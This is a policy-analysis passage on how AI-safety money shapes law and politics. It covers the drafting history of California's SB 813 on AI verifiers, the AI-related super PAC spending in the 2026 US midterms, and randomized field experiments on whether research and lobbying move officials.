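Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 on 21 February 2025. LegiPlex's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a version under which certification could protect developers in lawsuits. A fiscal note in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still referred to that version's "rebuttable presumption". If a patient sued the developer of a certified medical system, for example, the court would assume that the developer had taken proper care unless the patient proved otherwise.

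| Version | Who would oversee the verifiers | What the verifiers would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | California's Department of Justice | Certify AI systems | A presumption in favour of the developer |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify AI systems that met their requirements, and decertify those that stopped meeting them | Presumption gone |
| June 2026 | A seven-member commission that would also write standards | Assess whether systems went well beyond the legal minimum | None at first; the July amendments made an audit relevant but not conclusive |
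| Signed, September 2026 | An existing state agency | Assess risks and how to measure them | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

In January 2026 the bill's opponents included technology trade groups, Consumer Attorneys of California, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The last three were gone by July, when the list included only TechNet, a local business association and the California Chamber of Commerce. The end of certification may have satisfied some of the three, though the lists do not include reasons.

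By July the supporters included Omidyar Network, the Little Hoover Commission (a state oversight body), several groups worried about AI's effects on children or privacy, and Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms and would gain from more auditing. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two sponsors of SB 53, would support the bill only if it was amended. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners so that the governor would not control a body that set safety standards. McNerney agreed to give each house one appointment.

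The commission was soon dropped. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would have to go through California's required public procedure for regulations. Committee staff suggested using working groups or putting the commission more fully inside an existing agency. The final law gives the job to the Government Operations Agency and requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

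GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. By 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating verification organisations, including technical expertise and independence, and procedures for removing them. The verifiers must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and any funding changes that could affect their independence. But the law does not require any company to hire a verifier. It also lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided the payment does not depend on the result. That falls short of Brundage's rule that companies should pay auditors but not select them.

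Even the help in court may be small. In a guide to the new rules published by Mondaq, a law firm calls the exact meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A company could probably have presented a competent safety audit as evidence of care even without the law.

A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may perform audits. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, sets rules on conflicts of interest and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. It addresses a problem that technology trade associations raised in their letter against an earlier version of the bill, which was that AI auditors had no common standards and faced no professional consequences for misconduct. Committee staff concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to mandatory audits,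 which no California law had yet imposed. SB 813 and AB 1405 start to close the gap, but neither requires anyone to undergo an audit.

The Senate first passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January. It approved the final version by 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Newsom signed it on 9 September. The second vote came after both the Hugging Face attack and the removal of the commission, so the extra support cannot be attributed to the attack alone.

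In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney said the law "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of Newsom's first panel. The panel did recommend outside assessment, but the claim is misleading about the order of events, because McNerney introduced the bill four months before the panel's final report. The report was political ammunition in Weiss's sense, since it gave an endorsement that looked independent to a plan its sponsor already had.

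### From voluntary checks to mandatory ones

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered the agency to finish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 instead of January 2028. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, such as placing verifiers inside the companies' laboratories and requiring them to check the companies' safety frameworks. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named the advisers, including Hadfield and Rob Reich, the critic of big philanthropy, who hoped the work would "accelerate the scientific practice of AI testing and evaluation".

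The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, brings the scheme much closer to Hadfield and Clark's original. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set mandatory standards. Licensed verifiers would turn these into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. In an emergency, state officials could also order a model shut down immediately, though its developer could challenge the order in court. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

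The report departs from the market idea on one point, suggesting that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose whom to hire, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Having the state assign evaluations would relieve that pressure but also remove much of the competition between verifiers that regulatory markets depend on.

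The recommendations are not yet law, and legislators could not introduce the new bills they require until December. But the recommendations show how an academic proposal can keep its influence after politics has weakened it. The compulsory part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme was missing from Fathom's version and from the law, but it came back when the governor asked a panel that included Hadfield what the state should do next.

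Virginia's measure only directs a joint legislative commission to evaluate the framework, though Fathom announced that the state had become the first "to advance" it through legislation. The measure passed one chamber 84 to 14 and the other 40 to 0, margins that are easier to get for a study than for a rule. In Congress, a draft bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would make large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

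Illinois required audits without Fathom's framework. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July requiring major developers to undergo annual independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. This makes it harder to credit Fathom with the general move towards outside checks on AI, which was under way in several places. Fathom's more distinctive contribution was the role of a specially designated verifier.

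### Comparison with the American Legislative Exchange Council

People who worry about outside groups writing laws are often thinking of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation founded in 1973. Its members include state legislators and companies, who meet in task forces to approve model bills that the legislators can introduce in their states. Companies, trade associations and foundations supply nearly all its money. The public could not easily read the model bills until activists published more than 800 of them in 2011.

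In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity tried to count how often state legislators copy model bills of any kind. They used software to compare the wording of nearly a million bills with known models. Over an eight-year period, legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely, about 1 per cent of the total. More than 2,100 of those copies, roughly a fifth, became law.

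Legislators may copy the bills they already expect to succeed, so the count does not show that copying helped a bill to pass. It does show that some voters and legislators could be misled. One widely copied model, the Asbestos Transparency Act, sounds as if it protects people exposed to asbestos, but makes it harder for them to sue.

In a 2014 article, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared state bills with ALEC's model bills to find out which legislators copied them. Copying was more common where legislators had little time and few staff, and among legislators who were conservative or new to the job. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for allies who are short of resources.

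On that evidence, California should be one of the states least dependent on outside drafts, because it has a full-time legislature with professional committee staff. The history of SB 813 supports this. Fathom's sponsorship got the subject onto the agenda, but the bill lost the presumption that would have protected certified developers, and staff and opponents later took out the commission. The Assembly committee's 23-page analysis of SB 813 discusses seven other California bills as well as bills from Illinois and Congress. A state without such staff might have passed something closer to the sponsor's first draft.

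Copy-detection software would probably miss most of this influence. Fathom promoted the same framework in Virginia and California, but Virginia's study and California's law share little wording. According to TechNet, an Ohio bill also proposed verification organisations, and Connecticut was planning a pilot. An organisation that spreads an idea and lets each legislature write its own text can affect many laws without leaving copied text to detect.

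Fathom's method is also easier to defend than ALEC's was. Fathom proposed a public bill under its own name, and opponents had 18 months to attack the text, whereas ALEC's legislators could introduce a company's preferred wording as if it were their own. But neither organisation gives voters a complete picture of who is paying.

### When drafting a law is research

Drafting a statute can be part of research. Suppose a law professor thinks the state should license AI verifiers. To write the law, she has to say what a verifier may refuse to test, who pays it, and what happens if two verifiers disagree. She may find that no workable definition exists and give up the idea. If she succeeds, she can publish the draft as an appendix to her paper so that other scholars can look for loopholes.

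Now suppose she emails the same appendix to a state senator and offers to help him introduce it. The text hasn't changed, but she is now trying to get a measure adopted and is writing to someone who can vote for it. This is lobbying in the ordinary sense, and it also counts as lobbying for tax purposes unless a committee asked for the draft in writing. If a donor paid for her time in both cases, the first grant paid for research and the second paid partly for advocacy.

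This distinction does not reliably predict political consequences. A senator's aide might find the appendix online during a crisis and copy it into a bill, while the emailed draft goes unread. The Center for AI Policy published a complete bill that nobody had introduced, while Hadfield and Clark published only an argument, most of whose main features have since appeared in legislation sent to a governor.

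The clearest difference between a bill's sponsor and a scholar who drafts one in an appendix is the work that follows the first draft. SB 813 needed somebody to find a legislator to author it, answer the Chamber of Commerce and decide which parts to give up. A scholar may be right to refuse to drop the mandatory part of her scheme, and refusing won't make her paper worse, but a sponsor who refuses may end up with no bill. A donor who wants to know which kind of work he is funding can ask who will be paid to negotiate once the text is finished.

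## Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 congressional elections, donors on both sides of the argument over AI regulation tried to influence who won. They spent mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Hardly anyone would call this spending research, so the results give some idea of what openly political money buys.

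### The three groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It began in August 2025 as a super PAC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its affiliates include Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), each received $10 million from Leading the Future in the second quarter of 2026.

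The network announced $140 million in commitments early on, NDTV Profit reported, but not all of it arrived. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. The parent super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Public First campaigns for stricter AI rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) tied to three PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, its largest known donor, gave another $20 million in July, which would take the total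 past $100 million.

Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action may not use the company's two gifts, which total $40 million, to influence the election of any candidate. But the gifts can still increase campaign spending. If the group would otherwise have spent $20 million of other donors' money on public education, a $20 million gift for that purpose frees that money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

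Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group backed by tech workers, started in June 2026 with the stated aim of countering groups like Leading the Future. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, put its fundraising at $11.7 million across a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

Published totals for this spending vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The figure in WYSU (2026), for instance, comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, and only runs through the middle of the year.

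| Amount | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | OpenSecrets, in WYSU | AI-focused super PACs, congressional races, to mid-July |
| $50.7 million | Sledge, from federal filings | Both main networks, primaries only |
| $48 million | An analysis shared with Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |
| $28.4 million | Hashim and Irwin | Leading the Future and affiliates, to mid-October |
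| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, whole campaign |
| Over $63 million | Public First, in NDTV Profit | Its own spending on the midterms |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, far more than the tracker found in congressional races. The $54 million is also nearly double what Hashim and Irwin had counted less than three weeks before the vote. Spending on state races, such as the at least $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race, explains only a little of the difference. Any estimate of what each dollar achieved is therefore rough, even before considering whether the spending affected the results.

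### The race Alex Bores lost

The largest sum went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him as a warning to other politicians. It was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who then lost his seat.

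Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. The group's ads attacked him over his former job at the data company Palantir and the sources of his support, so they gave voters little reason to change their minds about AI regulation. Super PACs on the safety side spent over $19 million supporting him, more than $13 million of it from Public First's Democratic arm. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher by roughly 39 per cent to 35.

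Outside spending on the two sides was almost equal. Lasher, who won, had $8 million plus at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg on his side, against $19 million on the other. He also had endorsements from the governor and from Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat.

Bores had been a long shot from the start. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, his chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 per cent and Lasher's was 61 per cent. On the day before the vote, the figures were 31 and 68. The other candidates' combined chance had fallen from 29 per cent to 1, and Bores had gained 21 of those 28 points while Leading the Future was attacking him. The attacks may have made him better known, and they helped to bring his backers' money into the race, so their $19 million was partly a response to the $8 million spent against him. He might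 have risen anyway as weaker candidates faded.

The polls don't show which of these explanations is right. In March each side had its own poll and claimed that its advertisements were working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, with some showing him ahead. He lost by four. If the advertisements for him had added five points to his vote and the attacks had taken five away, the result would have been the same as with no spending.

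Even if the attacks caused Bores to lose, their political consequences depend on how differently Lasher votes in Congress, and the difference may be small. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on a choice between two supporters of the same AI safety law. That is about seven times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first class of Horizon fellows.

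The attack's clearest effect was on fundraising by Public First Action, which said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organisers attributed this to anger at spending against candidates who favour regulation. After the race, OpenAI's employees also objected to Brockman's donations.

### What the November results can show

Democrats won control of Congress in November, Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes voters angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Many were also angry about AI data centres, and voters rejected them in 40 of the 41 local and state ballot measures that Stan mentions.

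Leading the Future lost its biggest bet on a competitive general-election race. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the money came in the final weeks, as a seat that had seemed safe began to look vulnerable. The timing matters for judging the spending, because a group that backs candidates in trouble will often lose even if its advertisements help them.

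Leading the Future had a better record than Public First across the whole campaign. NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed (85 per cent), with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom ten won (59 per cent).

These percentages mostly reflect whom each network chose to support. For example, a network that backs 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning each and eight with a 40 per cent chance each should expect about 41 winners, even if its advertisements change no votes. A network that backs 17 candidates with a 60 per cent chance each should expect about ten. These chances are invented, but Leading the Future did back many candidates in safe seats. Fortune (2026) noted in June that AI PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super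 PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Tech Influence Watch tries to correct for this by sorting races according to forecasters' ratings. In *Election results*, White treats a race as competitive if forecasters call it a toss-up or say it leans one way. For other races, she records whether the money backed the likely winner. She counts dollars as well as seats. In the primaries for 88 seats, super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries together got the result they wanted in 80, but 28 per cent of their money went to the losing side. The losses were concentrated in expensive races.

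Sherrod Brown's two campaigns show the risk of inferring the influence of campaign money from election results. The crypto industry spent over $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost, and $64 million against him in 2026, when he won. In both years, the winner belonged to the party that did well across the country.

The winners' actions in office may matter more than whether the advertisements elected them, and some winners have already disappointed their backers. After Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds in Florida, he supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. The group also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. On the other side, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote leading state AI laws in California and Colorado and will enter Congress with policies they already held.

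A donor who wants to stop a law has an advantage, since a bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A few dozen friendly senators could therefore help the industry a great deal. But the same requirement makes Leading the Future's own main goal harder, since overriding state laws also takes an act of Congress.

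### Candidates who keep quiet

Some scholars of campaign finance worry less about who wins than about what candidates stop saying. If the threat of spending is enough to silence a candidate, the group never has to buy advertisements, and nothing appears in the spending records. If a network spends $8 million to beat one candidate and 40 others quietly drop AI regulation from their platforms, only the one race appears in the records, even though most of the effect is on the other candidates.

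Leading the Future began by threatening a wave of negative advertising against candidates whose policies it thought would hold back American AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats a remark by Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, that the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers. Fear of such attacks also helped the group's opponents raise money. Carson told NOTUS that Public First wanted candidates to know the "Death Star" would not destroy them for discussing AI policy. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because politicians might otherwise feel unable to speak.

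There is less evidence that candidates actually stopped talking about AI. The main source is Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and says in *The Flood* that conspicuous industry spending has led some candidates to avoid the subject altogether, but this is one observer's judgement. Axios concluded the day after Bores lost that future candidates would not necessarily avoid AI safety, and dozens of Democrats went on to win in November after campaigning against technology companies. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and that politicians no longer seemed much afraid of it, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

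The Democrats who ran against the industry talked largely about data centres and jobs. A candidate can promise to block a data centre, which is popular, and still say nothing about licensing advanced models or testing them for dangerous capabilities, the policies safety donors care about most. With so much other talk about technology, few voters would notice the omission.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the threat of attack spending changes candidates' positions on AI safety rules. One way would be to compare candidates in close primaries, where an attack could end a career, with candidates who had no serious challenger, before and after August 2025. If support for safety rules was 40 per cent in both groups beforehand, and afterwards was 30 per cent among the vulnerable candidates and 50 per cent among the secure ones, the threat would be a likely cause of the 20-point gap. Research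 funding can have the same hidden effect if a think tank drops a study that its main donor would dislike.

### Which donors the public can see

Super PACs have to name their donors, but 501(c)(4)s do not have to, and when a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the filings show only the organisation's name. In the first half of 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for using this arrangement to pass at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. The group had publicly named only one donor, Anthropic, whose gift could not be used for elections, so the money must have come from donors voters could not identify.

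This was legal and fairly common. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the network openly, told Transformer that it seemed "pretty standard". But Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue, and its main opponent, Leading the Future, was more transparent about its donors. At the time, Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors. Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, but it did not use that group as its main way to influence elections.

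Donors to research can stay anonymous at least as easily. Private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so those grants can be traced. But a rich person can give directly to a research institute, or through a donor-advised fund like those that supported Horizon, without being publicly identified. The law therefore requires more disclosure of a $1,000 gift to a super PAC than of a $10 million gift to an institute whose staff help draft an executive order.

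The usual justification is that readers can check a study without knowing who paid for it, though a reader who checked METR's results would not learn why donors had funded those tests rather than others. Transformer's critics of Public First were willing to accept anonymous giving for ordinary issue advocacy, such as polling and educational events, and objected only when the money reached elections. Anyone who thinks research programmes and elections can change the law equally has reason to want the same disclosure for both.

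### Whether advocacy is underfunded

Some people in AI safety think too little of the movement's money has been political. The Center for AI Policy, which drafted its own licensing bill, closed in 2025 after it ran out of funds. Its former executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, then argued that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and that the ratio should be reversed. In his view, there are already plenty of good proposals, but almost nobody to turn them into bill text or press legislators to pass them. He guessed that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which is not enough to find a good paper without help.

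Green-Lowe also counted about four grantmakers with an academic style of work for every one with a background in advocacy, and suspected that grantmakers were funding what they understood. A former colleague thought the ratio of researchers to advocates was closer to five to one, and estimated that advocacy received less than 3 per cent of all AI safety funding.

These estimates predate most of the campaign money described above. Once Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, it was harder to say that donors were ignoring politics. Green-Lowe could reasonably answer that primary advertisements are a poor substitute for years of meetings with congressional staff. But the ratio of researchers to advocates cannot alone show that additional money should go to advocacy. Three researchers for every advocate might be too many or too few, depending on how much each accomplishes.

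His most direct evidence is his own group's record. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, one of which expanded the powers of a safety office. That is more than most research grants can show, although the edits affect government action only if the bills become law. The same former colleague admits that nobody really knows how much difference the group made. He also accepts that it hired too quickly and lost two of its founding team, so its failure to raise money may be weak evidence of how donors see advocacy in general.

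Funders have reasons to hold back from advocacy. A clumsy advocate may use up the patience of an official whom a better one could have persuaded. Advocacy can also make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that later blocks a good one, whereas a failed study usually wastes only the money. Some Democrats told Curi that Guardrails Alliance could backfire, because its campaigns against members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

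Leicht expects the money that will follow the AI companies' stock market listings to rouse opponents and make the whole subject suspect if it goes to a few conspicuous groups. His main example is Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill in Congress, which would have written the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in return, overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements focused on the overriding of state laws, linking this to murders and school shootings, and left out the safety provisions.

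Leicht fears that politicians who might try an unusual compromise on AI safety will learn from this to avoid the issue. If so, safety money would be causing the silence that safety donors say they are fighting. Leicht says he liked the draft, so he is not neutral, and he concedes that it was probably never going to pass. He wants donors to stay in politics but build a wider range of groups, so that no single group decides which compromises are acceptable. The Bores race supports his general point, because Leading the Future's narrow and visible attack roused its opponents and cost it a $25 million gift.

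Green-Lowe, who wants more advocacy, and the cautious funders, who want less, both assume that a dollar spent on advocacy changes policy more than a dollar spent on research, for better or worse. The donor who calls research the smaller exercise of power makes the same assumption. They offer little evidence that would test it. Green-Lowe relies mainly on a plausible account of how Congress works, and the cautious funders rely on a plausible account of how campaigns go wrong. The midterms provide little support for either side, because tens of millions of dollars had produced no clear change in the law by November and the new Congress had not yet met.

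Green-Lowe also says the main AI safety funders never told him how many meetings, edits or press mentions would count as success, and that they have no better measure for a governance paper. This complaint may matter more than his ratios. If he is right, the funders have spent years supporting both advocacy and governance research without keeping records that could show which did more.

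## Field experiments on policy information and lobbying

Some other fields have the records that AI safety funders seem to lack, because economists and political scientists have persuaded officials, lobbyists and campaigners to choose at random whom they contact. If a lottery decides which legislators get a briefing, the briefed and unbriefed groups should otherwise be much alike, so any later difference between them comes from either the briefing or luck. None of these experiments concerned AI, but they come closer than election results or case histories to measuring how research and lobbying each affect official decisions.

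### Brazilian mayors and a tax letter

In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors from across Brazil met for training in Brasília. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The instructor showed the mayors a template, presented the results of trials in which such letters had raised payment, and gave them a policy brief to take home. Another 937 mayors at the training were not invited to the session.

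Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The estimate was also 10.3 points when based only on finance officials' answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

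38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and the 10.3-point gain applies to those who did. The average gain across all invited mayors was about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3). The smaller figure is fairer to compare with most lobbying experiments, which count everyone the lobbyist tried to reach.

Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, and they bring in revenue, so few mayors had a reason to resist them. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If so, the mayors were following advice from an organisation they trusted, and the findings mattered less than the paper's title suggests.

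In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, the same researchers tested whether findings change minds. They asked the officials to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then offered them the result of a real study. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see it, and they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change their guess at all.

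The officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than statistical theory recommends. If someone moves a share w of the way from their prior belief to a study's result, then w / (1 − w) should be proportional to the number of people studied. A study from Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one from Jamaica, so someone who moved 20 per cent of the way towards the Jamaican result should have moved 73 per cent of the way towards the Colombian one. The officials' actual weights imply a move of only about 31 per cent. A donor who pays for a much bigger study may therefore get a more reliable result that is not proportionally more persuasive.

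### Briefings in a Southern statehouse

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether briefing legislators on a bill affects whether they support it. The study covered 76 members of the lower house in an unnamed Southern state and 16 bills to help military veterans. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random, and a staffer from the legislature's Veterans Caucus explained them in person. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had discussed with the staffer and 8.1 per cent of those they had not, a difference of 5.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2.

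Cosponsoring a bill is a public commitment, but it does not make the bill law. Only six of the 16 bills reached a floor vote, and only one of those drew any opposition. That bill contained a drafting error, which the staffer pointed out before the sponsor corrected it. Among legislators who had not heard about the error, 93 per cent voted for the bill. Support was about 17 points lower (standard error 9) among those who had. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that legislators listened to the content of the briefings.

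The conditions were also unusually good for a briefing. The legislature had few staff and had abolished its committee on veterans, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. A legislator considering an AI bill is likely to also hear from several companies and advocacy groups, so one more briefing may have less effect. The briefings seemed to work mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Hall and Deardorff would expect lobbying to work the same way, since they see it as help for allies.

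### Cities that set aside their own results

If governments usually failed to act because they lacked evidence, they should act on their own successful trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, checked what happened after 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve government services. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter or e-mail, for example to see which led more people to pay an overdue fine. City staff had helped to design the new versions, which cost little and had already cleared any political objections.

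Even so, the cities kept the new version after only 27 per cent of the trials. The rate was 30 per cent for trials with a clearly positive result and 25 per cent for the rest, including those where the new version had seemed to do worse. Adoption rose with the size of the improvement, from 17 per cent in the bottom third to 38 per cent in the top third, but that gap could be due to chance.

Whether the city had already been sending a letter of that kind mattered most. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they already sent such a letter, but kept the letter in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had introduced it. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, while experts the researchers asked to predict the results had expected 11. Existing letters were not randomly assigned, so some other difference could explain part of the gap, although the gap persisted when the researchers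 compared trials within the same city.

DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. An office that already sends a letter every month only has to change the text, while a new letter needs someone to take charge of it. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful measures. The researchers also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in places that already sent some kind of reminder, though they note that another model could explain this.

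Much of what advocates do is get leaders to make something a priority. The study did not test whether outside pressure would have helped, but it gives donors some reason to doubt that a sound finding is enough by itself.

### Lobbyists armed with research

The closest comparison between the two kinds of work comes from the same Southern legislature a year later. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, again used 16 veterans' bills, this time with 81 legislators and two messengers. The messengers were the caucus staffer and a disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans as a volunteer and knew many of the legislators. Each visited legislators assigned by lottery, and both presented the same information.

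Being on the advocate's list changed cosponsorship by −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so there was no sign that he helped. The staffer's effect was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, after adjusting for two popular bills that had by chance come up unusually often in his meetings. Before that adjustment he seemed far more effective, as legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills assigned to him for discussion, against 16.3 per cent in the control group.

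Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust policy information from staff and are wary of it from lobbyists. They may be right, but this experiment alone can't establish that. The staffer's adjusted effect could be due to chance. So could the difference between the two messengers' effects, which is about 5 points with a standard error of roughly 4 if the estimates are independent. The previous year's briefings, which dealt with different bills, support the conclusion more strongly.

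The staffer may not have been a typical aide, either. Zelizer, one of the paper's three authors, appears to have delivered the more successful briefings himself. He says in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the first year's meetings on the caucus's behalf, and Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part in both years.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-staffed legislature. In 2016 and again in 2017, the in-house lobbyist for a private college asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the education budget. For each item, a random half of the legislators also received a page of research. The research included, for example, the fact that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications for building grants, and the claim that the grants helped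 to create 10,000 jobs. The rate of supportive tweets was 1.4 percentage points lower with the research in the first year and 0.9 points lower in the second, but both differences were well within the range of chance.

These two experiments show that research added nothing measurable to a request from someone with an obvious interest in the answer. They do not show what lobbying achieves, because every legislator got the lobbyist's request. The final experiment, in 2018, did not contact the control group. The president of a trade association for colleges e-mailed 96 legislators about student aid and left out 100 others, and nobody in either group tweeted in support. The paper reports an effect of zero with a standard error of zero, which overstates the precision. With no tweets from 96 people, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

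Random assignment also makes lobbyists behave unnaturally. The college's lobbyist needed to lobby all the party leaders, so the researchers dropped them from the study. He presumably thought the leaders were the people most worth persuading. The experiments also took place when the text of most of the bills was nearly settled, which left little chance to influence the drafting.

Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, by Yan, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Grose and colleagues, lobbying legislators' aides over dinner about an education budget item raised the legislators' public support for it by 12 points, but lobbying the aides in the capitol building did not work.

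### Calls from voters and meetings for donors

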